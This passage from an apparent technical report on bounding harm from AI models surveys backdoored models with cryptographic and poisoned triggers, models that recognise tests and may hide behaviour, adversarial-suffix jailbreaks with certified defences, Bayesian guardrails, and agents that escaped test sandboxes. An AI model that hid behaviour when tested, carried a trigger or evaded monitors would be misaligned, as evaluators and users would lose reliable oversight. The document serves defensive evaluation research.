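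These constructions also limit some of the methods in earlier sections. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same outputs but can't be changed by gradient descent. Fine-tuning such a network would recover no hidden behaviour, although an evaluator would surely notice that training had no effect.

Verification can also fail to establish that a network is robust. Suppose a training method always produces networks that small changes to the input can't fool, and someone can plant a backdoor of the second kind in them, so that every input has a nearby input that flips the answer. An efficient verifier can't tell the robust networks from the backdoored ones, so if it certified the first group it would also certify the second. A sound verifier therefore has to reject nearly all the networks in both groups or take infeasibly long. The argument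 doesn't apply where the weights satisfy an easily checked condition, such as a low enforced Lipschitz bound.

One remedy that doesn't require finding the backdoor is to average the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input. This limits how sharply the average can change as the input changes, no matter who trained the classifier. The remedy fails if the trigger changes the input by much more than the noise does.

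### Whether training can hide a trigger this well

Srivastava accepts that these are constructed worst cases and that the theorems don't imply typical trained models have such triggers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) gives a reason to think that one common way of planting triggers can't produce the cryptographic kind.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds training examples that pair trigger inputs with a harmful response. If training on these examples installs the trigger, the training procedure can learn the trigger rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a model that recognises the trigger about equally well. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

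Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the rules applied to lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Three other rules came from published attacks. The attacker and the defender each trained on 10,000 examples with the trigger, plus others without it.

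| Trigger rule | Accuracy of the attacker's model | Accuracy of the defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

Guessing gives 50%. With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

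Kaneko's proof assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, but an evaluator who has seen only clean tests has none. At one trigger per million test inputs, collecting 10,000 examples would take ten billion random tests. So the result removes the cryptographic obstacle, but the passive bound still applies.

Access to the weights can help evaluators find examples. Kaneko used an existing search method to look for strings that made the backdoored model give its harmful response. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, the examples found this way were as useful as correctly labelled ones. When the trigger required ten strings together, most runs failed. The search also requires the evaluator to know the harmful response in advance, which an evaluator looking for unknown harms wouldn't.

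Kaneko's result does not apply to attackers who write the trigger directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness of training, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues. To rule out cryptographic triggers, an evaluator therefore has to trust whoever ran the training or check how they ran it.

The other main objection is that a real trigger would probably leave traces. The proofs require the unsafe model to match the safe one exactly on every input without the trigger, but training a model to behave badly in one situation may slightly change how it behaves elsewhere. Srivastava presents an extension as covering this kind of partial leakage, but its stated condition still requires an exact match when the trigger is absent and only lets the two models' outputs overlap when it is present. The extended adaptive formula should also reproduce the original theorem at $c = 1$, but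 it contains a factor $1-c$, which is zero there. It is therefore still unknown how quickly the bounds weaken when a trigger leaks.

### Models that recognise tests

A model might also learn a trigger that nobody planted, namely any sign that it isn't being tested. In that case $d$ is close to 1, and $e$ is the share of tests that the model mistakes for real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use when asked. Twelve models judged records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a random test record gets a higher "this is a test" score than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each scored highest among their company's models. The real records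 came from public sources, so they may differ from what a company's users send.

AUROC doesn't determine $e$. A model that misbehaved only when it was almost certain it was in real use would need to recognise only the clearest cases, so it could have a very low $e$ even with a mediocre AUROC.

Models may also recognise tests without being asked whether they are in one. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published evidence of this, including Anthropic's attempts to detect such recognition from a model's internal activity. Anthropic found signs of it in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of a test for destructive actions, and under 1% of real conversations.

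These figures are far from the conditions in Srivastava's example. If a model suppressed all harm in the 26% of tests it recognised and behaved normally in the other 74%, the harm rate in deployment would be about $1/0.74$, or 1.35 times the rate in testing, which is a manageable correction. At 99.9% recognition, the factor would be 1,000. Because 26% is an average, the model could still recognise particular tests nearly always, and it could also recognise tests in a way that Anthropic's method doesn't detect.

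Whether models act on this recognition is less clear. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research saw more covert behaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they inserted reasoning about being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's work on the model of that name. Suppressing the model's internal signs of test recognition made it modestly more willing to assist with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator, but most other results changed little. Anthropic suggested that asking whether a request is a test may be one way the model spots misuse, in which case it would also ask this in real use.

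Other evidence suggests that recognising a test has little effect on a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. The problem may be growing, as Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats test recognition as a limitation of its alignment results and says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

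To measure how differently a model behaves in test-like and realistic contexts, an evaluator has to report results for each separately. One average over a benchmark that mixes the two can't measure the difference, as Vishwarupe and colleagues prove with two models and an equal mix of contexts. One model shows a behaviour in every test-like context and in no realistic one, while the other shows it half the time in both, so both models average 50%.

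If test conditions make harm more likely than real use does, the rate of harm in testing is an upper bound on the rate in deployment. If models hide the behaviour in tests, the rate in testing is a lower bound instead. In one worked example, a test finds scheming (the covert pursuit of unapproved aims) in 5% of runs, and the developer tolerates up to 10%. If the model's recognition that it is being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25% and the model should have failed.

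### Estimating the harm rate with a probe

An evaluator with access to the weights may be able to detect the trigger inside the model with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts whether the trigger is present. The probe's quality $g$ is its sensitivity (the share of trigger inputs it flags) plus its specificity (the share of other inputs it does not flag) minus 1. If both are 90%, $g = 0.8$.

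If the probe flags a share $q$ of deployment inputs, the share that contain the trigger is

$$p = \frac{q - (1 - \text{specificity})}{g}.$$

When this probe flags 30% of inputs, for example, 25% contain the trigger. Srivastava combines $p$ with estimates of the average harm with and without the trigger. The theorem says that the resulting harm rate is within $r$ of the truth, except with probability $k$, if the evaluator has at least

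$$\frac{18}{g^2r^2}\ln\frac{12}{k}$$

inputs from deployment and as many from testing. For $g = 0.8$, $r = 0.05$ and $k = 0.05$, that is about 62,000 of each. The number doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in tests.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator has samples from deployment, which nobody has before a release. Substituting other data, such as traffic from an earlier model, adds an error of up to $L$ times the total variation distance between that data's distribution and the deployment distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. An evaluator who can judge the outputs on real deployment inputs doesn't need a probe, because Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result used in Srivastava's proof, gives the same accuracy from 738 judged samples.

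The probe is more useful when evaluators can't judge deployment outputs, for instance because the conversations are private. But then the proof has a gap, because it uses the test samples to estimate the harm on trigger inputs. If only one test input in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 62,000 will probably include none. The derivation also contains an algebra error, so its formula for the average harm on trigger inputs can be wrong when the probe is imperfect. For example, if 25% of inputs contain the trigger and only those cause harm, each with a harm of 1, the formula gives about 0.84 for the probe above instead of 1.

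An evaluator can avoid both problems by counting every trigger input as maximally harmful. The harm rate is then at most $p$ plus the average harm on inputs without the trigger. By the same inequality, estimating $p$ to within 0.05 takes about 1,150 deployment inputs, and nobody has to judge the outputs.

The evaluator still has to know how accurate the probe is, and measuring its sensitivity requires examples of the trigger. Suppose the evaluator believes the sensitivity is 90%, but for this trigger it is 10%. If the specificity is 90%, the probe flags 10% of inputs whether or not they contain the trigger. The formula then gives $p = 0$, even if half of all deployment inputs contain the trigger.

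Current probes for test recognition may be well below $g = 0.8$. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple probes on six models separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. If the probe's scores for both kinds of prompt are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to a $g$ of at most about 0.29. Srivastava's formula would then require about 470,000 samples of each kind.

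Some triggers are easy to recognise when they arrive, even though nobody can find them in advance. In the signature construction, an evaluator who has located the checking component in the weights can run it on every incoming input and catch each valid signature. Kaneko describes a proof by Paul Christiano and colleagues that this isn't possible for every model. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who can choose the model's function directly can build in triggers that no efficient method reliably flags, even given the weights and the triggered input.

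## Limits on harm enforced while the system runs

A developer who can't find a model's hidden trigger can still control which outputs leave the system. If a check blocks every output that breaks a rule, the rule holds for every input, including untested ones. The evaluator then has to show that the check works, which can be much easier than showing that the model is harmless. However, the check also blocks some harmless outputs.

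### Comparing each answer with a model that never sees the prompt

A health service's chatbot is meant to answer only health questions. It refuses a user's request for help with tax fraud, but provides a five-point plan when the user adds a string of odd characters to the request. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes how to limit the probability of such an answer by adding a second, much smaller model, the guide, trained only on texts about the permitted topic. The guide calculates the probability of an answer without seeing the prompt, so the prompt cannot change the probability it gives to a particular answer.

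$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the main model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $G(y)$ is the guide's probability of the same answer, and $N$ is the answer's length in tokens. The algorithm, called VALID, works as follows.

1. The main model generates an answer $y$.
2. The system returns $y$ if $P(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\,G(y)$, where $k$ is a threshold that the developer sets.
3. Otherwise the main model tries again. After $t$ failed tries the system declines to answer.

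The threshold has to grow with $N$ because even for good answers the two models' probabilities drift further apart with every token.

The bound follows in two steps. On a single try, the system returns a particular answer $y$ only if the main model generates it, which has probability $P(y \mid x)$, and only if that probability is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. So one try returns $y$ with probability at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Adding up $t$ tries gives, for the whole system $M$,

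$$M(y \mid x) \le t\,2^{kN}\,G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit is the same for every prompt an attacker could write.

Suppose two answers have ten tokens each, and the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the on-topic answer and 0.01 in the off-topic one. With $k = 2$ and one try, the limits are:

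| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the main model | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| Probability under the guide | $9.8 \times 10^{-14}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| Limit, $2^{20}\,G(y)$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

The system would reject the off-topic answer even if an attacker found a prompt that made the main model certain to give it. The answer can get through only on a prompt for which the main model gives it a probability of at most $10^{-14}$, so the attacker would have to send that prompt about $10^{14}$ times.

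Short answers have much weaker limits. In this example, the limit for a single off-topic token is 0.04, which doesn't rule out an attacker extracting a forbidden text one token at a time.

### From one forbidden answer to all of them

The bound covers a single answer, but most attackers would accept any of many. If $10^{14}$ ten-token answers are forbidden and each has a limit of $10^{-14}$, the limits add up to 1, which does not constrain the elicitation probability.

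Adding up the limits for ten-token answers and one try shows that the probability of any forbidden answer is at most $2^{20}$ times the probability that the guide would write one. An evaluator could estimate the guide's probability by sampling from it. If a million samples contain nothing forbidden, the rule of three gives an upper bound of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Multiplying by $2^{20}$ gives about 3, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 million samples with nothing forbidden. For 100-token answers, the factor is $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, and the evaluator could not draw enough samples.

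Emde and colleagues can't compute a bound for the whole forbidden set, so they take a dataset of forbidden answers and report the highest limit for any answer in it, which they call a domain certificate. The certificate is sound for the answers in the dataset. For the whole forbidden set, it can be too low but not too high, like the worst harm found in testing.

They suggest that a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year should aim for a certificate of about $10^{-9}$. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so that certificate is enough if it covers one particular forbidden answer. If 1,000 forbidden answers each had that limit, the combined bound would allow about 315 of them a year.

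The method restricts off-topic answers strongly in experiments. Emde and colleagues tried it on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science and medical questions. When they set $k$ so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of the off-topic answers in each experiment had a limit below $10^{-10}$. A certificate for a whole dataset costs more, because it depends on the answer with the weakest limit. In the medical experiment, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. A certificate of $10^{-5}$ meant rejecting 15% of on-topic answers with one try. The score on a medical benchmark fell as the certificate became stricter:

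| Domain certificate | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

A question counts towards this score only if the main model picks the right option and the system would also accept the correct written answer. Allowing more tries reduces refusals but raises the limit in proportion to $t$.

A model that stays on topic can also still cause harm. The guide doesn't take the question as input, so it may accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often one should shower, because that would be a fine answer about tax returns. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical chatbot could still give dangerous medical advice. The approach suits systems with a narrow purpose, because a general assistant has so many permitted topics that its guide would have to give a fair probability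 to almost any text.

### Checking the prompt with parts removed

Some attacks leave a harmful request intact and add text to it. In 2023, researchers showed that an automated search could find strings of about 20 tokens, mostly gibberish, that made models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense against such additions called erase-and-check. A filter, which is a judge for prompts instead of outputs, checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

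Suppose an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so if the filter flags the original, the system blocks the attacked prompt, whatever tokens the attacker added. The share of unaltered harmful requests that the filter catches is therefore a lower bound on the share it catches under attack, and the evaluator can find this bound without running any attacks.

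Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92% of 520 harmful requests, so on average at most 8% of those requests can get through with any suffix of up to $d$ tokens. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, caught all 120 requests in its test set. The zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 2.5%, at 95% confidence, on the share of new requests from the same source that would get through.

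The same argument works for text added elsewhere, as long as the system checks every way of removing it. If the attacker inserts one block of tokens at an unknown place, the system has to try every block of up to $d$ tokens. If the attacker scatters single tokens through the prompt, it has to try every set of up to $d$ tokens, and the number of checks is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$$

for a prompt of $n$ tokens, including the additions. For $n = 50$, the numbers of checks are:

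| Tokens the attacker may add | At the end | In one block anywhere | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 148 | 20,876 |
| 6 | 7 | 286 | 18 million |
| 20 | 21 | 811 | $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ |

On one graphics processor, erase-and-check with DistilBERT took about 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, the average time rose from 0.32 seconds when $d = 2$ to 28 seconds when $d = 6$. Kumar and colleagues know of no existing attack that scatters its tokens.

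Every extra check is also another chance to block a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently each time, 21 checks would block 2% of harmless prompts and 811 checks would block 56%. DistilBERT still accepted at least 98% of harmless prompts in all three settings, probably because Kumar and colleagues had also trained it on shortened versions of harmless prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster as the number of checks grew.

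Variants that need less computation don't provide the guarantee. When Kumar and colleagues checked a random 30% of the shortened versions, they still caught more than 90% of the prompts from one automated attack, but a random sample may leave out the one version that matches the original request.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker only adds text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) points out that it doesn't apply to a prompt in which no removable part carries the attack. The ordinary rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested are like this, since erasing parts of them wouldn't restore the original request. The filter has to recognise each rewording without the help of erasure, and its accuracy on one collection of harmful requests doesn't show that it will.

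### Blocking an action if a plausible theory predicts harm

Filters for prompts and answers need a fixed definition of what is forbidden. But an AI agent's actions can cause harm in ways that depend on facts nobody is sure of, such as how a machine will respond to a command. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes bounding the risk of each action just before the system takes it, and rejecting the action if the bound is too high.

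*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics of a guardrail that uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory assigns a probability to what the system has observed so far, and a probability of harm to any proposed action. A theory's weight after these observations is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to them.

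| Theory | Weight after the observations | Probability that the action causes harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The weighted average probability of harm is about 0.16. A guardrail that rejected only actions with an average above 0.2 would allow this action, although the action is very likely to cause harm if theory C is true.

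For independent observations from a fixed distribution, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product, here C, and uses its probability of harm, 0.9, as the bound. The theorem requires a set of distinct theories that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the true one among them and given a prior weight above zero. It then holds with probability 1 that, from some point on, the bound is never below the true probability of harm. The proof is short. With enough observations, the true theory ends up with the highest weight. Write $w$ and $h$ for the weight and probability of harm under the true theory, and $w'$ and $h'$ for those of the theory with the highest product. Then

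$$w\,h' \;\ge\; w'\,h' \;\ge\; w\,h,$$

and dividing by $w$ gives $h' \ge h$. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so an evaluator can't tell from it whether the bound is valid yet.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never get the highest weight, but with probability at least $1-\delta$, its weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues explain this by comparing the reciprocal of the true theory's weight to a share price that isn't expected to rise. If the price had more than a probability $\delta$ of ever growing by a factor of $1/\delta$, someone could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling when it did, which is impossible if the price isn't expected to rise.

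The guardrail for dependent observations therefore keeps a list of plausible theories. It ranks theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of that theory and those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays on the list forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. In that case, the highest probability of harm given by any theory on the list is an upper bound on the true probability of harm, for every action at every moment. In the example, $\alpha = 0.2$ keeps A and B and gives a bound of 0.2, while $\alpha = 0.05$ also keeps C and raises the bound to 0.9. Like optimal uncertainty quantification, this method takes the worst case over everything compatible with the evidence, but it also drops theories that become too implausible.

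The required $\alpha$ can be very small. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a thousand and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005, so a theory with a weight of one in ten thousand could block an action.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines the average reward of each arm, which gives 1,024 possible theories, all with the same prior weight. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, but the machine explodes and ends the game if a reward exceeds a threshold. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

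With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem requires an $\alpha$ close to zero, again below 0.00005 for 1,024 equally likely theories and a $\delta$ of 5%.

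At larger values of $\alpha$, the estimates exceeded the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of these overestimates were for fairly safe actions. When an action's true probability of harm was 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated it at large $\alpha$.

Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent often died when the guardrail allowed any action with a probability of harm up to 0.1. Twenty-five actions at that limit would have a 93% chance of killing the agent. To keep the risk for a whole game below 5%, the limit for each action has to be about 0.2%. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would need a far lower limit.

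### If the true theory is missing

The bound is reliable only if the true theory is among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only theories with any prior weight are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. The posterior weights swing back and forth forever, and each theory comes close to certainty infinitely often. For an agent, the missing theory may be the only one that predicts a particular disaster, in which case the guardrail can keep reporting a low bound until the disaster happens.

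Adding more theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but leaves less prior weight for each. With a million equally likely theories, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00000005 for the same $\delta$, so a much larger number of far-fetched theories can block an action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as their first open problem, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help limit it.

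Computation is another obstacle. The slot machine example has few enough theories to calculate exactly, but a realistic system would have to estimate the weights and search for the most cautious plausible theory each time it acts. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to do both. They also want bounds that need only partial theories, because a theory that explained all the data would be too large to handle. Bengio argues that such estimates can improve with more computing power alone, so safety could improve as AI systems get more powerful. But a trained estimator makes mistakes, and the agent might learn to propose the actions whose risk the estimator underestimates. Correcting for these errors is also an open problem.

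The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn a rule in ordinary language into an event with a probability, though they suggest keeping several interpretations of the rule as separate theories. They also consider an agent that tampers with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well, so the data can't show which one the guardrail should use. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both stay on the list, and the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, provided tampering is harmful under the true theory.

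### Caps outside the model

An evaluator can establish some limits on harm without a theory of the model or the world. Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies from an account, and the bank refuses any payment that would take total spending above $1,000. The agent can't lose more than $1,000 through the account, whatever prompt it receives or trigger it contains. The evaluator needs evidence that the bank enforces the limit, but doesn't need to access or test the model.

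The cap limits direct loss through only one channel. The same agent might email customers false information or agree to a contract worth far more than $1,000. If every channel is identified and has its own cap, the total direct loss is at most the sum of the caps. That total grows with the number of copies of the agent and the number of times the caps reset. Two hundred copies, each with a $1,000 limit that resets every month, could lose $2.4 million in a year.

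Many caps limit the number of actions rather than the harm. If a developer limits an agent to 100 emails a day, the daily harm is at most 100 times the harm that the worst email could do, but the cap doesn't limit how harmful that email could be. A spending limit avoids this problem because it restricts the loss directly.

A cap on harm holds only while something enforces it. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents undergoing security tests had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The agents were supposed to stay inside their test environments, so a bound that assumed they would stay there would have been false.

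An evaluator can test whether a limit is enforced, and a spending limit may be simple enough to check completely. It is harder to check that a capable agent will stay inside a computer network, because the agent can search for flaws in the software that contains it and may find some that the testers missed.

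## Combining the bounds into one claim

Most evaluations need several of these methods, because the evaluator can sample some kinds of use but not others. Suppose a shop wants to release a customer service chatbot that can issue refunds. The shop asks for an upper bound on the share of conversations in which the bot pays a refund it shouldn't. The evaluator can bound that share separately for each kind of use and add the bounds.

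### From groups to a total

1. Fix the target. Here it is the harm rate per conversation over the next month, for one version of the bot with its refund tool switched on.
2. Divide all use into groups that don't overlap.
3. Bound each group's harm rate by whatever method the available access allows.
4. Give every group without such a bound the trivial one, a harm rate of 1.
5. Choose an overall confidence level and divide the permitted chance of error among the statistical bounds.
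6. Multiply each bound by the group's share of use, and add up the results.

If group $i$ has a share $w_i$ of all use and a harm rate $r_i$ of at most $U_i$, then

$$r = \sum_i w_i\,r_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\,U_i.$$

In the logs from the shop's previous bot, 97% of conversations are ordinary and 2.9% are hostile. The other 0.1% fit neither group, for instance because they are in a language the evaluator can't test. The evaluator draws conversations at random from the first two groups, runs them on the new bot and finds no wrongful refund. For 95% confidence overall, the evaluator allows a 2.5% chance of error for each tested group, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the zero-failure formula.

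| Group | Share of use | Clean tests | Upper bound on harm rate | Share × bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 30,000 | 0.000123 | 0.000119 |
| Hostile | 2.9% | 3,000 | 0.00123 | 0.000036 |
| Untested | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Total | 100% | 33,000 | | 0.00116 |

The harm rate is therefore at most about 0.00116 (rounded up), or one conversation in 860. The untested 0.1% supplies some 87% of that.

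A sound bound can replace a test result in any row. If the payment system refused every refund in the untested group, that group's bound would be 0 instead of 1. But all the rows must describe the same system. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded runs of a telecom support agent. One rule forbade restoring a phone line after the records showed its contract had ended, and the agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. A gate that checks each tool call before it runs would have rejected the forbidden call in all 30. The rule therefore holds without exception for an agent with the gate, but the other test results don't apply to that agent, because no recording shows what it would do after the gate rejects a call.

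### Sharing the confidence level

Each of the two statistical bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 5%. If both are true, the bound on the total is also true. Huang proves the same for several rules that one system has to follow, adding the bounds and the chances of error without requiring the tests to be independent. If the evaluator had used 95% confidence for each group, this argument would guarantee only 90% confidence for the total.

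*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) applies this to a system that answers medical questions and abstains when it is unsure. The paper certifies a separate error rate for each group of questions, and divides the permitted chance of error among the groups and the cut-offs it tries.

Dividing the tests among groups can raise the combined bound much more than dividing the chance of error does. With 30,000 clean tests of a single group, the bound is about 0.0001 at 95% confidence. If the evaluator instead splits that group into 100 equal parts, each with 300 tests and a 0.05% chance of error, the bound for each part, and so for the total, is about 0.025, or 250 times as high. The stricter confidence level accounts for only a factor of 2.5, and the rest comes from having fewer tests per part. Separating two groups makes sense only if they need different methods, test distributions or assumptions.

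Adding separate bounds also gives a slightly pessimistic result, because it allows for bad luck in both groups at once. An evaluator who had planned to analyse all 33,000 tests together could instead use the highest total harm rate that would have left every test clean with a probability of at least 5%. That rate is about 0.0011, so the bound would be only slightly lower.

The evaluator should decide on the groups and how to divide the error among them before seeing any results. Otherwise they could draw the group boundaries around the failures and call the failing group rare. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance.

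### What would lower the bound

The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Upper bound on the total harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00116 |
| Ten times as many clean tests in both tested groups | 0.00102 |
| Unlimited clean tests in both tested groups | 0.00100 |
| Untested share is 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 0.00026 |
| 300 clean tests of the untested group | 0.00019 |
| Hostile share is 5.8% instead of 2.9% | 0.00119 |
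| Untested share is 0.3% instead of 0.1% | 0.00316 |

Running 300 tests on the untested group lowers the bound by 84%, even though three groups now have to share the 5%, while another 297,000 tests of the groups already covered lower it by 12%. The 300 tests have to be random draws from the untested group, which makes up 0.1% of traffic, so the evaluator would need to search about 300,000 logged conversations to find them. Finding the conversations won't help if the group is untested because nobody on the team can judge the outputs.

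The shares of traffic are also estimates. Suppose the 0.1% comes from a random sample of 10,000 logged conversations, ten of which fitted neither tested group. The true share could be as high as 0.19%, which would raise the total to about 0.0021. This calculation splits the 5% among three statements and treats the hostile share as known. An error in the hostile share matters much less, because each extra 0.1% of hostile use adds about 0.000001 to the total, while each extra 0.1% of untested use adds almost 0.001.

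Shares can also change after the release. If attackers learn that the bot is easy to fool in an untested language, they will switch to it, and a figure from last year's logs won't include them. The shop can keep measuring the untested share and recompute the total when that share changes.

### From harm rate to expected loss

So far every wrongful refund has counted the same, whether it was for $5 or $500. Suppose the payment system refuses any refund above $500. The expected loss per conversation is then at most

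$$500 \times 0.001155 \approx \$0.58.$$

With 10,000 conversations a day, the average loss is at most about $5,800 a day. The worst single loss is still $500, and no number of clean tests will lower it.

The shop could set a different cap for each group. If it limits refunds to $20 in conversations that fit neither tested group, the expected loss is at most $500 \times 0.000155 + 20 \times 0.001$, or about 10 cents. That is a sixth of the earlier figure, with no extra tests. For this to work, the system must recognise such conversations as they happen.

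A bound on the harm rate doesn't bound expected harm unless the loss per use is also capped. Suppose one use of a system in a million causes a loss of $10 billion. The harm rate is far below 0.00116, but the expected loss is $10,000 per use, and it has no upper limit if the size of the loss has none.

The worst AI risks are uncapped in this way. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition sets a minimum but no maximum, so even a proven limit on the probability of severe harm would not cap the expected harm. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi makes a similar distinction about accidents during training. Some expected interference with other people's systems could be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did, but unbounded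 damage might be very different.

### When an assumption fails

An error in one group's bound changes the total by that error times the group's share. If the judge catches only half of the wrongful refunds, both tested bounds double, but the total rises only from 0.00116 to 0.00131. If some hostile messages are up to ten times as common in real attacks as in the tests, the hostile bound rises tenfold and the total rises to 0.00148.

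Now suppose attackers have found a new technique, and the hostile tests reveal nothing about it. The bound for the hostile group goes back to 1, and the total rises to about 0.03, 26 times as high, even though that group supplied only 3% of the original total. If the tests for the ordinary group failed in the same way, the total would rise to 0.97. A reviewer who looks only at the largest term would miss these risks, because that term comes from the untested group, whose trivial bound is the only one in the table that can't be false. Recomputing the total with each assumption removed in turn would reveal both risks.

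Some assumptions support several bounds. If a second team tests the bot on fresh conversations and also finds no harm, it is less likely that the first team just drew an unlucky sample. But if both teams use the same judge, they will both miss any harm it can't detect.

The telecom runs include a measured example of this. An automatic check of the final outcome marked 231 of the 456 runs as failures. Huang trained a monitor on the check's results, and it raised an alarm in 161 of the 231. Two unrelated methods with the same alarm rates would have agreed on about 93. The higher agreement doesn't confirm the check's results, because the monitor learned from them and had the same blind spot. The check passed 22 of the 30 runs with a forbidden line restoration, and the monitor detected none of the 30. Huang counts sources that share labels as one piece of evidence.

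A model that recognises tests could create the same problem on a larger scale. Kaur argues that if a model uses the same strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits how much the evaluator can learn from all the tests combined, however many kinds of evidence the evaluator collects.

Independence matters even more when a developer relies on layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers, so that if one fails the others can prevent or limit the harm. Suppose a sandbox (a closed environment for running the model) fails to contain 1% of escape attempts, and a monitor misses 1%. Only 0.01% of attempts get past both if the failures are independent, but 1% do if the monitor misses the same attempts that defeat the sandbox. Without further evidence, 1% is the lowest bound the developer can safely claim.

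### A reviewer's checklist

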